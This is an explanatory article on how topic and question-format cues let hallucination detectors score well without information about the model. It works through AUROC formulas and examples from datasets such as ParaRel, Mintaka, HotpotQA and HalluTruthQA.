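# Shortcuts in hallucination-detection datasets: how topic and question format predict a model's errors without examining the model

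## What does a hallucination-detection dataset test, and where can a shortcut enter?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Hallucination detection is the attempt to tell the two apart automatically. Researchers train and score detectors on datasets of factual questions, each paired with a model's answer and a label for whether that answer was correct. They hope a detector will pick up something about the model, for instance that it never stored the fact in question. But some questions are harder than others, and a reader can often guess which from the wording alone. A detector that has learned only to make that guess may score well without learning anything about the model. The wording is then a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the labels in one dataset without the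 ability the dataset is meant to test.

### One question, from prompt to score

Much of the field still follows a design that Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) used early on in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, although the models they tested (OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon) are now outdated. They asked Falcon-40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters, "Which Scottish hero was made the guardian of Scotland in 1297?" The model answered Robert the Bruce. The dataset's reference answer is William Wallace. A program converts both texts to lower case and checks whether the reference occurs anywhere in the model's answer. Here it does not, so the item receives the correctness label "wrong". Falcon-40B correctly placed the resort town of Sliema on Malta, and that item received the label "right".

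String matching is a crude way to mark an answer, but it did well here. The three authors marked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the program on 98. In one of the two disagreements, the model had only repeated a question about which prime minister was the 1st Earl of Stockton, and the program marked this correct because "Earl of Stockton" was among the accepted answers. Such errors do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of question than when they are random. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe questions that have several true answers when the dataset lists only one. For Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, only "physics" is accepted. A detector can learn to rate answers to all questions of that kind as less likely to be correct, which will improve its score against the dataset's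 labels.

In these datasets, "hallucination" means any wrong answer. In everyday use, the word suggests something narrower, that a model lacks a fact and makes one up. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports on questions with two candidate answers, and on separate, simpler questions about the two facts that decide between the candidates. One configuration of Anthropic's Claude answered both simpler questions correctly in about 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong candidate. So even a detector that perfectly predicted whether each answer was correct would not show whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

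The detector also needs an input. One common input is the hidden state, the vector of numbers inside the model that represents the text so far. The model has one such vector at each layer and token position. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model produces its first token. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. The other common input is a confidence score, a number calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens. A simple example is the probability of the first answer token.

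A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden states. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses a linear probe as its baseline. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state u by a learned weight, adds up the products and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, giving p = σ(w·u). Training changes only the weights w, not the language model. Snyder and colleagues used a slightly larger classifier, trained it on a random 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%. A random split puts the same topics and question formats into both parts, so a cue that worked in training still works in the test.

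Hallucination prediction takes place before the model answers, while hallucination detection in the strict sense takes place afterwards. The difference in accuracy can be small. In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama3-8B on NQ-open, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, the classifier was 74.9% accurate using the hidden states of the question and answer, and 70.2% accurate using those of the question alone.

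### How AUROC works

Detectors score answers by how likely each is to be right. Most studies summarise these scores with AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half.

| Answer | Correctness label | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.7 |
| C | wrong | 0.6 |
| D | right | 0.4 |
| E | wrong | 0.4 |

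Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A and B each score higher than both C and E, which gives four points. D scores lower than C, which gives no points, and ties with E, which gives half a point. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. It depends only on the order of the scores, so raising A's score to 0.99 would not change it. A detector that gives every answer the same score gets an AUROC of 0.5.

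That last property makes AUROC preferable to plain accuracy when labels are lopsided. Falcon-40B answered only 6% of the birthplace questions correctly, so a detector that labeled every answer as wrong would be 94% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC has its own weakness, however, because it compares answers to different questions. Snyder and colleagues used four question sets, on which Falcon-40B's accuracy was 67% (trivia), 45% (capitals), 33% (company founders) and 6% (birthplaces). Their classifier on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 on the separate sets and 0.82 when they pooled all four. Pooling adds pairs such as a trivia question answered correctly and a birthplace question answered incorrectly. A classifier that can distinguish trivia from birthplace questions will rank many of those pairs correctly even without any information about Falcon.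 The study did not test whether this explains the rise, and the smaller Falcon-7B showed no such rise, with a pooled score of 0.71, near the bottom of its range for the separate sets. Still, pooling did not help the classifier on Falcon-40B's output probabilities (0.62, against 0.60 to 0.66 on the separate sets), which is roughly what one would expect if those probabilities carry less information about the topic.

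In that study, internal activations mostly outperformed output probabilities, but newer work has not found this to be generally true. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), confidence scores gave a higher AUROC than probes on every model tested above 410 million parameters, and the advantage of probes is that they can act before the model answers.

### Two kinds of information in one vector

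Seo and colleagues divide the information in a hidden state into two kinds. Question-side information can be read from the question itself, such as its topic or whether it offers a choice of answers, and is the same whichever model answers. Model-side information depends on the model, such as whether it has stored the fact or how strongly it favours one answer. A probe receives both kinds in the same few thousand numbers and is trained to use whatever predicts the label.

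Everything the model writes next depends on its internal representation of the question, so its hidden state must contain information about topic and format. A high AUROC thus shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but not whether that information comes from the question or the model. Seo and colleagues try to separate the two by subtracting AQE, the score of a baseline built on a small separate text encoder. A confidence score is a single number, so it has less room for information about the question, though it may well be higher on easy topics.

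In the extreme case, a dataset's labels don't depend on the model at all. Seo and colleagues give the example of SelfAware, which was meant to test whether models know the limits of their knowledge. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model, whatever that model has stored about mountains, so understanding the questions is enough to get a perfect score.

Ordinary datasets fall somewhere in between, and even a very simple baseline can find some signal in the question alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that reads the last prompt token and predicts whether the model's program will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length, measured without access to the model, gives 0.657. The analysis sensibly also subtracts the linear effect of length from the hidden states. But length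 is a very crude measure of a prompt, and a baseline that also included the kind of task might come closer to the probe's score.

Some of the evidence for early warning signs inside models is open to the same doubt. Alnuhait and colleagues cut the last three tokens off each question, and their classifier for Llama3-8B on NQ-open still reached 66.8%. They take this as a sign that hidden states can reveal a coming error before the model has finished reading. They may be right, but the result fits a cue in the question itself, such as its topic, at least as well. The topic is usually clear even when the shortened question may no longer identify the fact being asked for.

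In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations taken after the question and before any output. They found that "I don't know" replies correlated closely with the probe's score. Declining to answer is the model's own behaviour, so the probe seems to track something about the model, not only about the question. This evidence is not decisive, because models may also decline more often on recognisably obscure questions.

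It is still reasonable to use question-side information. Someone who knows that a model is poor at birthplaces is right to distrust its answers about them. But a detector that relies on this information can fail when the questions change. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues generalised poorly to questions that need mathematical reasoning. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors with settings tuned on the RAGTruth dataset did no better than a random classifier on the Dolly dataset. A drop that large suggests that the detectors had fitted something specific to RAGTruth, though it does not show what.

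### Systems that did without half the input

Visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture, had the same problem years earlier. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trained a system on the questions without the pictures. It got 48.2% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best system that used the pictures. This was partly because people had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. For questions that began "Do you see a", the answer "yes" was right 87% of the time.

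GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of visual questions, without seeing the images, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). Training a text-only model on MMMU's own questions improved its score only slightly, so most of GPT-4o's score probably comes from general knowledge rather than patterns peculiar to the dataset. Prompt wording also matters. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess.

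Natural language inference gives a cleaner example. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the hypothesis. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Paid workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and they had developed habits for each one. They often used "nobody" or "no" in contradictions, and they tended to write longer hypotheses when the statement might be true but didn't have to be, because they added a reason or a purpose.

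In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier, which used only the hypothesis, did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and no better on the other four. On one of the six it reached 86.6% accuracy, while the best published system that also used the premise reached 80.6%.

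### What such a baseline proves

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to test a dataset with a partial-input baseline. Researchers keep one part of the input, remove the rest from every training and test example, then train a classifier from scratch and test it. If it does well, the labels can be predicted without the missing part, and the dataset is to that extent "cheatable".

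If a classifier that gets only part of the input does badly, the dataset may still contain a shortcut. Feng and colleagues showed this by copying every SNLI example three times, once for each label, and replacing the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot beat chance on this data because it gets identical inputs with conflicting labels, but a classifier that also gets the premise can read the answer from it. Real data can contain milder versions of this shortcut. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%.

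A successful baseline also does not show that another system, trained on the full input, relies on the same cue. Gururangan and colleagues thought the systems of the day relied on it heavily. The best of the three they tested correctly classified 93.4% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 72.7% of those it had missed. Since the hypothesis-only classifier by definition got none of the second group right, the full system must have used some other information.

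Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether a model relies on the cue. They took examples that a classifier could solve from the cue, kept the sentence containing it, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. A model that followed the cue would now be wrong. They report accuracy consistently above 70%, but their table shows 42% on the 50 examples where the edit changed a hypothesis from merely possible to one that follows from the context. The title therefore claims somewhat more than the data support. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to judges of AI agents' failures. It moves one cue within a record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue.

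In hallucination detection the partial input is the question, and a question-only baseline is a classifier that receives the question and nothing from the model under test. A hard question is more likely to draw a wrong answer, whereas a hypothesis in language inference should reveal almost nothing about its label on its own, so a question-only score above 0.5 need not mean that anyone built the dataset carelessly. As in language inference, a low score does not rule out shortcuts, since the answer text can also contain cues, and a high score does not prove that a particular probe relies on cues in the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, reports that across questions the hidden states did not beat every classifier that read only the visible text, but they still carried a signal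 that separated two answers to the same question.

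## How do uneven error rates across topics reward a classifier that only recognises the topic?

Language models make more errors on some topics than others, so a classifier that recognises only a question's topic can roughly predict the correctness label. How useful that prediction is depends on how far apart the topics' error rates are. For two topics, a short formula gives its value exactly.

### Two topics

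Suppose a dataset has questions on topics A and B, and the model answers those on A more accurately. A classifier reads each question and outputs 1 if the topic is A and 0 if it is B, using no other information. Let a be the share of all correct answers that come from A, and b the share of all wrong answers that come from A.

To get the AUROC, draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and compare their scores. The classifier ranks the pair correctly when the correct answer comes from A and the wrong one from B, which has probability a(1 − b). The two answers come from the same topic with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and these ties count half. Adding the two parts gives

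AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + (a − b)/2.

If a equals b, knowing the topic does not help predict errors, and the score is 0.5. If every correct answer comes from A and every wrong one from B, the score is 1.

If a model answers 100 questions on each topic and gets 80% right on A and 20% on B, then 80 of its 100 correct answers come from A (a = 0.8), as do 20 of its 100 wrong ones (b = 0.2). A classifier that uses only the topic then has an AUROC of 0.80. With accuracies of 70% and 40%, 70 of the 110 correct answers come from A (a = 0.636), as do 30 of the 90 wrong ones (b = 0.333), and the AUROC is about 0.65.

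A topic-only classifier's AUROC depends on the average accuracy as well as the gap between topics. For two equal-sized topics with accuracies p and q (p > q) and average accuracy m, it is 0.5 + (p − q)/(8m(1 − m)). A ten-point gap between 55% and 45% yields an AUROC of 0.55. The same gap between 12% and 2% yields 0.69, because six in seven correct answers come from the topic with higher accuracy. Datasets of obscure facts, on which models are mostly wrong, are therefore more exposed to this shortcut than the gap alone would suggest.

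A classifier that only recognises the topic cannot rank two questions on the same topic. In the 80% and 20% example, same-topic pairs make up 32% of all pairs, and the classifier scores 0.5 on them. It ranks most of the other pairs correctly (64% of all pairs, against 4% ranked incorrectly). If it also had some real skill and ranked 70% of the same-topic pairs correctly, the overall AUROC would rise only from 0.80 to 0.86. Someone who sees only the 0.86 cannot tell that nearly all of it comes from the topic.

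### Many topics

With more than two topics, the best a topic-only classifier can do is to score each question by the model's accuracy on its topic. A correct answer then beats every wrong answer from a topic where the model is less accurate, and ties with the wrong answers from its own. If topic i supplies a share rᵢ of the correct answers and wᵢ of the wrong ones, and Wᵢ is the combined share of wrong answers from the less accurate topics, then

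AUROC = Σ rᵢ(Wᵢ + ½wᵢ).

In practice the classifier must estimate the model's accuracy on each topic from its training data. This is easy when a random split puts hundreds of questions per topic into the training set.

The formula helps explain why the activation classifier of Snyder and colleagues scored higher on Falcon-40B when they pooled their four question sets. If the sets were of equal size, a classifier that used only the set each question came from would get an AUROC of 0.76, given Falcon-40B's accuracy on each set. A classifier that ranked answers first by set, and then within each set as well as theirs did, would reach 0.80 or 0.81. That is close to the pooled score of 0.82, so topic is a good explanation for the rise. However, this is only a calculation, and pooling did not raise the score on the smaller Falcon-7B.

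### Equal numbers of questions do not help

Collecting the same number of questions on every topic stops one topic from dominating the average, but it doesn't change each topic's error rate, which the formula depends on.

Balancing the number of questions per topic can strengthen the shortcut. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions come from A and 100 from B, with accuracies of 80% and 20% as before. Then a is 720/740, b is 180/260, and the AUROC is 0.64. Cutting A down to the size of B raises the AUROC to 0.80, because a much larger share of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers then has one answer from each topic.

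*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic dataset of this balanced kind. Experts wrote 1,000 questions in each of four subjects, and a single model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, answered them all. Annotators labelled every response.

| Topic | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 647 | 353 | 35.3% |
| Science | 536 | 464 | 46.4% |
| Geography | 525 | 475 | 47.5% |
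| Islamic knowledge | 503 | 497 | 49.7% |

Putting these counts into the formula gives 0.556 for a classifier that recognises only the subject. So the equal numbers did not remove the effect, but it is small here because three of the four error rates lie within about three points of each other. The four subjects are also broad. A classifier that could tell dates of battles from names of rulers might pick up larger differences within "history" that the four totals don't show.

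The source of a question can act like a topic too. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that used two Arabic datasets, HalluTruthQA and HalluScore. HalluScore's creators had deliberately kept questions that consistently drew false answers from models. In one part of the contest, the development set mixed the two datasets, while the final test used only HalluScore. The winning system's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.77, and the scores of all ten other entries, including baselines, also fell. The organisers attribute this partly to the harder questions in the test.

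Another possible reason, though only a partial one, is that a detector could score higher on the mixture by recognising which dataset a question came from. The mixture held 800 answers from HalluTruthQA, of which roughly 45% would be wrong, and 500 from HalluScore. Even if all 500 HalluScore answers had been wrong, the source alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.79. The systems must also have used something else, which worked less well on HalluScore.

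### How large are the differences in practice?

Error rates can differ between topics much more than they do in HalluTruthQA. ParaRel groups short factual questions by relation, the kind of fact asked for, such as a person's field of work. Seo and colleagues used a version with 25,133 questions in 31 groups. LLaMA-3-8B answered about 54% of their test questions correctly, but this near-even balance came from combining groups that it mostly got right with groups that it mostly got wrong. When they plotted its accuracy for each group in the training data, the rates lay towards 0 or 1 rather than around 0.5. This fits the AUROC of 0.83 that their question-only baseline reached on ParaRel, the highest among the six datasets they tested. A classifier that only recognised the topic would get the same score on two equal-sized topics where the model's accuracies were 83% and 17%.

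*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) reports accuracy by relation for LAMA, an older test of the same kind. The figures come from the harder of its two sets of facts and are now too old to be more than an illustration. With handwritten prompts, accuracy was 73.7% on 232 facts about which country a city is the capital of and 10.0% on 592 facts about people's fields of work. A classifier that could only tell these two relations apart would reach an AUROC of 0.82.

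One might suspect that such differences are peculiar to test questions that a program has generated from templates. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, give some evidence against that. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, consists of 400 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. The three authors grouped the conversations into 24 topics by clustering the users' opening questions, and the error rate varied a good deal:

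| Topic | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Maths and number problems | 60.0% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60.0% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42.1% |
| Medical and health information | 36.4% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32.1% |
| Finance and investment | 28.1% |
| Casual conversation and greetings | 14.3% |
| Humour and jokes | 0.0% |

With equal numbers of maths questions and casual exchanges, a classifier that used only the topic would reach an AUROC of about 0.74. Some of that score has little to do with the model's knowledge, because greetings and jokes contain few claims that could be false. A detector can therefore do well by distinguishing requests for facts from other messages.

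The rates for individual topics are less reliable than the general pattern. Each topic has only 17 conversations on average, so changing a few labels would move a topic several places in the ranking. The ranking may also not hold for current systems, because the conversations date from April to August 2023 and came from 25 models, with Vicuna-13B supplying almost 46% of them. The annotators agreed only moderately about what counts as a hallucination (Fleiss's kappa was 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

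### What detectors take over from their training data

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) provides evidence on whether trained detectors actually learn the error rates in their training data. It combines six human-annotated datasets into one benchmark of 6,461 examples, covering tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions. The detectors have to mark the words in a response that are false or unsupported.

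Error rates differ widely between datasets, even for the same task. In summaries from RAGTruth, 3% of the words are marked as hallucinated, compared with 46.6% in summaries from an older dataset by Zhou and others. Huang and Lane found that detectors tended to reproduce the error rate in their training data. A detector trained on RAGTruth, where errors are rare, marked too few words in the other summarising datasets. One trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination, marked too many words in question sets where errors are rare. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.556 on questions where about a third of the words were wrong and 0.072 on questions where about 4% were wrong.

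This differs slightly from the topic shortcut, which requires a detector to give higher hallucination scores to some topics than to others. A detector whose scores are uniformly too high can have a poor F1 score but a good AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that learns the error rate of a whole dataset could presumably also learn a separate rate for each topic, if the topics are easy to recognise, but SHAM-Bench does not test this. Huang and Lane also warn that balancing right and wrong examples is not enough to prevent the problem they found.

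### Errors that come from the answer key

All the calculations above assume that the correctness labels are accurate. But labels can be wrong more often on one topic than on another, which creates a difference in measured error rates that the model didn't cause.

The question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, which accepts only "physics", comes from ParaRel. Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so the program marks two true answers wrong. Many people have worked in more than one field, so this happens throughout the relation. Seo and colleagues point out that a detector that has learned to expect errors there would do worse if someone corrected the answer key. In a more extreme example, SimpleQuestions, another dataset they examined, asks for "a TV action show" and accepts only *Genji Tsushin Agedama*, though many other shows would be correct.

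An incomplete answer key can make a topic look harder than it is. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in each of two equal-sized topics. The key for topic A is complete, but the key for topic B recognises only half of the model's correct answers. The recorded accuracies are then 60% and 30%, and a topic-only classifier gets an AUROC of 0.65, the same as in the earlier example with accuracies of 70% and 40%. The labels alone are not enough to tell whether a gap in accuracy is real or comes from an incomplete key.

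The faulty key also penalises a detector that can always tell whether an answer is true. With 100 questions per topic, the detector gives high scores to 30 true answers that the key marks wrong, so its AUROC against the labels is only 0.86. If it also learns to give topic B answers lower scores, its AUROC rises to 0.95. Training would push it to do this, even though it already judged every answer correctly.

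Strict matching causes a similar problem when an answer can take several forms. *Inside-Out* (2025) examines the relation that links a person to their spouse. Of 314,880 answers that a model produced, 669 matched the reference exactly, and a language model acting as judge accepted another 2,887. The researchers checked 135 of those 2,887 by hand, found 129 correct, and estimated that about 3,426 answers were right in total. Exact matching had found only about one in five of the right answers, but it still agreed with the estimated truth on about 99% of all answers because the great majority were plainly wrong. High overall agreement between a marking program and human markers, such as the 98 in 100 that Snyder and colleagues found with their more lenient matching, is therefore weak evidence that the program marks each relation accurately.

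### Ignorance or a labelling fault?

A low recorded accuracy on some topic may mean that the model lacks the facts, but a flawed answer key or a poor prompt can produce the same number. In LAMA, accuracy on questions about people's religion was 1.4% with a handwritten prompt and 53.0% with one optimised by a program, so the first figure evidently understated how well the model could answer them. On questions about people's fields of work, the same change raised accuracy only from 10.0% to 10.1%, which rules out a simple fault in the wording. The answer key may have marked correct answers wrong, since people often have several fields, and the model may also have known little about them.

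The most direct check is to re-mark a sample of the answers marked wrong in each topic, judging them by meaning, as *Inside-Out* did for its answers about spouses. If the gap in error rates between topics shrinks, the answer key caused the part that disappeared. A single sample from the whole dataset is not enough, because it may contain few answers from the affected topic.

Better questions can prevent some of these faults. Questions in Mintaka, a dataset of harder questions written by people, often include a detail that leaves only one possible answer, such as asking for the director of *Goodfellas* who also attended New York University's film school. Bekhouche and colleagues had their experts revise or remove questions with several defensible answers, and accept any wording with the right meaning, so an incomplete answer key probably doesn't explain the differences between topics in HalluTruthQA.

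The labelling rule may contribute to the uneven error rates. Annotators marked a response as hallucinated if any detail in it was false, even when the main answer was correct. They found 806 separate errors in the 475 faulty geography responses, and 399 in the 353 faulty history responses. If geography answers tend to include more figures and place names, they have more chances to contain an error. Judging only the main answer could rank the topics differently, and both rankings would be defensible descriptions of the model's performance.

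When the difference in error rates does reflect the model's ignorance, a detector that uses it is no longer exploiting a mistake in the dataset, but it is still limited. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that knows little history but does know about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that goes by topic will distrust the model's answers about Lincoln along with its other answers about history.

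## How does the form of a question give away whether the model will be right?

Two questions on the same topic can differ in how easy they are to answer by guessing. A model that can only guess has an even chance of correctly answering "Is Mont Blanc taller than Mount Rainier?" and almost no chance of correctly answering "How tall is Mont Blanc?" A classifier can tell these kinds of question apart by their wording, so it can predict that the model is more likely to get the first one right without any information about the model.

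### What guessing adds to accuracy

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share κ of the questions, each question offers m options, and the model picks one at random whenever it doesn't know. Then

accuracy = κ + (1 − κ)/m.

A model that knows 30% of the answers in every format and guesses the rest at random gets 65% right with two options, 47.5% with four, and 30% on open questions, where a random guess almost never succeeds.

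Seo and colleagues give this as the reason that accuracy on two-option questions is at least 0.5. That holds only if the model guesses at random when it hasn't learned the answer. A model that has learned a common misconception will choose the wrong option every time. If it has learned wrong answers to a share μ of the questions, its accuracy is κ + (1 − κ − μ)/m. With κ at 30% and μ at 50%, it gets only 40% of yes/no questions right.

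There is good evidence that models' wrong answers are often not random. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova et al., 2026) tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark of four-option questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers across questions reduced this to 26–27%. A shared misconception is one possible cause, but a confusing image or a mistake in the answer key would have the same effect.

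The formula also assumes that the model guesses each option equally often. If it always guesses "yes", and "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, its guesses are right 60% of the time.

### What a classifier gains from the format

Suppose 20% of a dataset's questions are yes/no questions, which the model answers with 85% accuracy, and the rest are open questions, which it answers with 30% accuracy. Among 1,000 questions, the yes/no questions account for 170 of the 410 right answers (41%) and 30 of the 590 wrong ones (5%). By the same formula as for two topics, a classifier that uses only the format has an AUROC of 0.68.

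*HopWeaver* reports a gap of this kind on questions that a program wrote by combining facts from several documents. "Bridge" questions lead to the answer through an intermediate fact, while comparison questions set two things side by side. Without the documents, the two models below gave answers that exactly matched the reference at these rates, according to *HopWeaver* (2025):

| Model | Bridge | Comparison |
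|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 50% |

If each comparison has two possible answers, a model that guessed on all of them would get 50%, as Qwen3-8B does. With equal numbers of the two kinds of question, a classifier that only told them apart would still reach an AUROC of 0.74 at predicting its errors. For GPT-4o, the guessing model puts κ at 38% on comparisons, not far above its 29% on bridge questions, so most of the 40-point gap could come from guessing. Both models are now old, but the calculation applies to any model that fails to answer many open questions correctly.

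### Accuracy by question type in Mintaka

Seo and colleagues report LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy for each answer type in the Mintaka dataset. The shares below come from *Mintaka* (Sen, Aji and Saffari, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset.

| Answer type | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 14% | 72.83% |
| Other text, such as a nickname | 0.1% | 63.15% |
| Date | 6% | 59.68% |
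| Named thing or person | 72% | 55.08% |
| Number | 7% | 40.11% |

These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.57 for a classifier that uses only the answer type. The advantage over chance is small because nearly three-quarters of the questions belong to one type.

The answer type does not always show how many options a question offers. "What movie had a higher budget, Titanic or Men in Black?" has a film title as its answer, but a model can still guess correctly half the time. Sen and colleagues asked for 2,000 yes/no questions and 2,000 comparisons among the 20,000. Yes/no answers make up 14% of the dataset, or about 2,800 questions, so if all the yes/no questions have yes/no answers, about 800 of the comparisons must too. That leaves roughly 1,200 comparisons under other answer types, mostly choices between two named things. A classifier can still recognize many of these by the word "or".

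### The conflicting figures for HotpotQA

HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions that draw on pairs of Wikipedia articles. Its bridge questions resemble those in *HopWeaver*. To say when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader must first work out who the singer is. Its comparison questions ask for a choice between two things or for a yes or no. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) added the yes/no form because a reader could answer some of the other comparisons from a single article. For example, reading about Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles. Yes/no questions still have only two possible answers, so they are no harder to guess.

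Seo and colleagues report that LLaMA-3-8B, without seeing the articles, answered 68% of bridge questions and 85% of comparison questions correctly. They also report that its overall accuracy on HotpotQA was 33%. These figures cannot all describe the same answers, because an average of two groups cannot be lower than both. Another table in the paper lists 42% of the answers as right and 62% as wrong, which adds up to 104%.

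One possible explanation is that the model got 68% of bridge questions wrong, which would mean its accuracy on them was 32%. *TASR* (2026), a paper about when a system should stop searching for documents, used a HotpotQA sample of 241 bridge questions and 59 comparisons, so about a fifth were comparisons. With that mix, accuracies of 32% on bridge questions and 85% on comparisons average to 42%, which matches one of the two overall figures. Seo and colleagues also report 29% accuracy after removing the comparisons, which is close to 32%.

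This is a conjecture, though, and it does not explain the overall accuracy of 33%. If accuracy was 29% on bridge questions and 33% overall, accuracy on comparison questions would have to be about 47%, well below the reported 85%.

The estimated size of the shortcut depends on how the figures are read. If comparisons make up a fifth of the questions, the printed figures give a format-only AUROC of 0.57, while reading the 68% as an error rate raises it to 0.67. Using 29% and 47% gives 0.57 again. Someone therefore needs to recount the answers before HotpotQA can show how strong the format cue is.

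Guessing would not explain the whole gap even if the 32% and 85% figures were accurate. A model that knew about 70% of the answers and guessed the rest from two options would score 85%, so guessing would add only 15 of the 53 points. The rest would have to come from other differences between the formats, such as the extra fact that a bridge question requires.

### When a lucky guess counts as knowledge

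A lucky guess gets the same correctness label as an answer based on knowledge. This harms the evaluation even if every question has the same format, so that format can't help a classifier predict correctness.

LLaMA-3-8B answers 72.83% of Mintaka's yes/no questions correctly. Under the guessing model, κ is therefore 2 × 0.7283 − 1, or about 0.46, and LLaMA-3-8B guesses on the other 54% of questions and gets half of them right. Lucky guesses then make up about 27% of all its answers and about 37% of its correct ones.

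Suppose a detector gives 1 to every answer the model knew and 0 to every guess. The known answers, 63% of the correct ones, all rank above the wrong answers. The other 37% are lucky guesses, which tie with the wrong answers, and AUROC counts each tie as half. The detector's AUROC is therefore 0.63 + 0.37/2, or about 0.81, even though it separates known answers from guesses perfectly.

These numbers are calculated from the guessing model, not measured, and they depend on its assumptions. If LLaMA-3-8B had misconceptions about 10% of the questions, κ would be 0.56 and the perfect detector would reach 0.88. If it had no misconceptions but answered "yes" by default, and 60% of the correct answers were "yes", κ would be 0.32 and the detector would reach only 0.72. Partial knowledge also complicates the calculation, because a model that vaguely recalls a mountain's height is neither guessing at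 random nor certain.

The loss is smaller in a mixed dataset than in one made up entirely of yes/no questions. In Mintaka, yes/no questions supply only 18% of the correct answers, and lucky guesses on them make up about 7% of all correct answers. If guesses on the other question types never succeeded, a perfect detector of knowledge would score about 0.97 on the whole dataset.

Lucky guesses also mean that training for a higher score would push even a perfect detector of the model's knowledge towards using the question's format. In the earlier example, where 20% of questions are yes/no with 85% accuracy and 80% are open with 30% accuracy, such a detector has an AUROC of 0.96. If it also ranks guesses on yes/no questions above failures on open ones, its AUROC rises to 0.998.

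Strict answer keys cause the opposite mistake, marking correct answers as hallucinated. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares several labelling methods with human judgements of factual correctness, and finds that labels requiring close agreement with a reference answer mostly err in this way. This should affect open questions more than yes/no questions, because open answers can be phrased in more ways. If the key rejected a quarter of the correct open answers in the same example, a true accuracy of 40% would appear as 30%, and the format-only AUROC would rise from 0.64 to 0.68.

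Lenient string matching can mark a wrong response correct when the reference answer is short, because it finds "no" in "I do not know" and "4" in "14". Yes/no and numerical answers therefore need a stricter rule than names do, such as matching whole words.

### Numbers and questions about the present

Accuracy on Mintaka was lowest for numerical questions. Some ask for a count, such as how many astronauts have been elected to Congress. The model must then recall every member of a group, and missing one makes the answer wrong. A classifier can recognise many of these questions from the words "how many".

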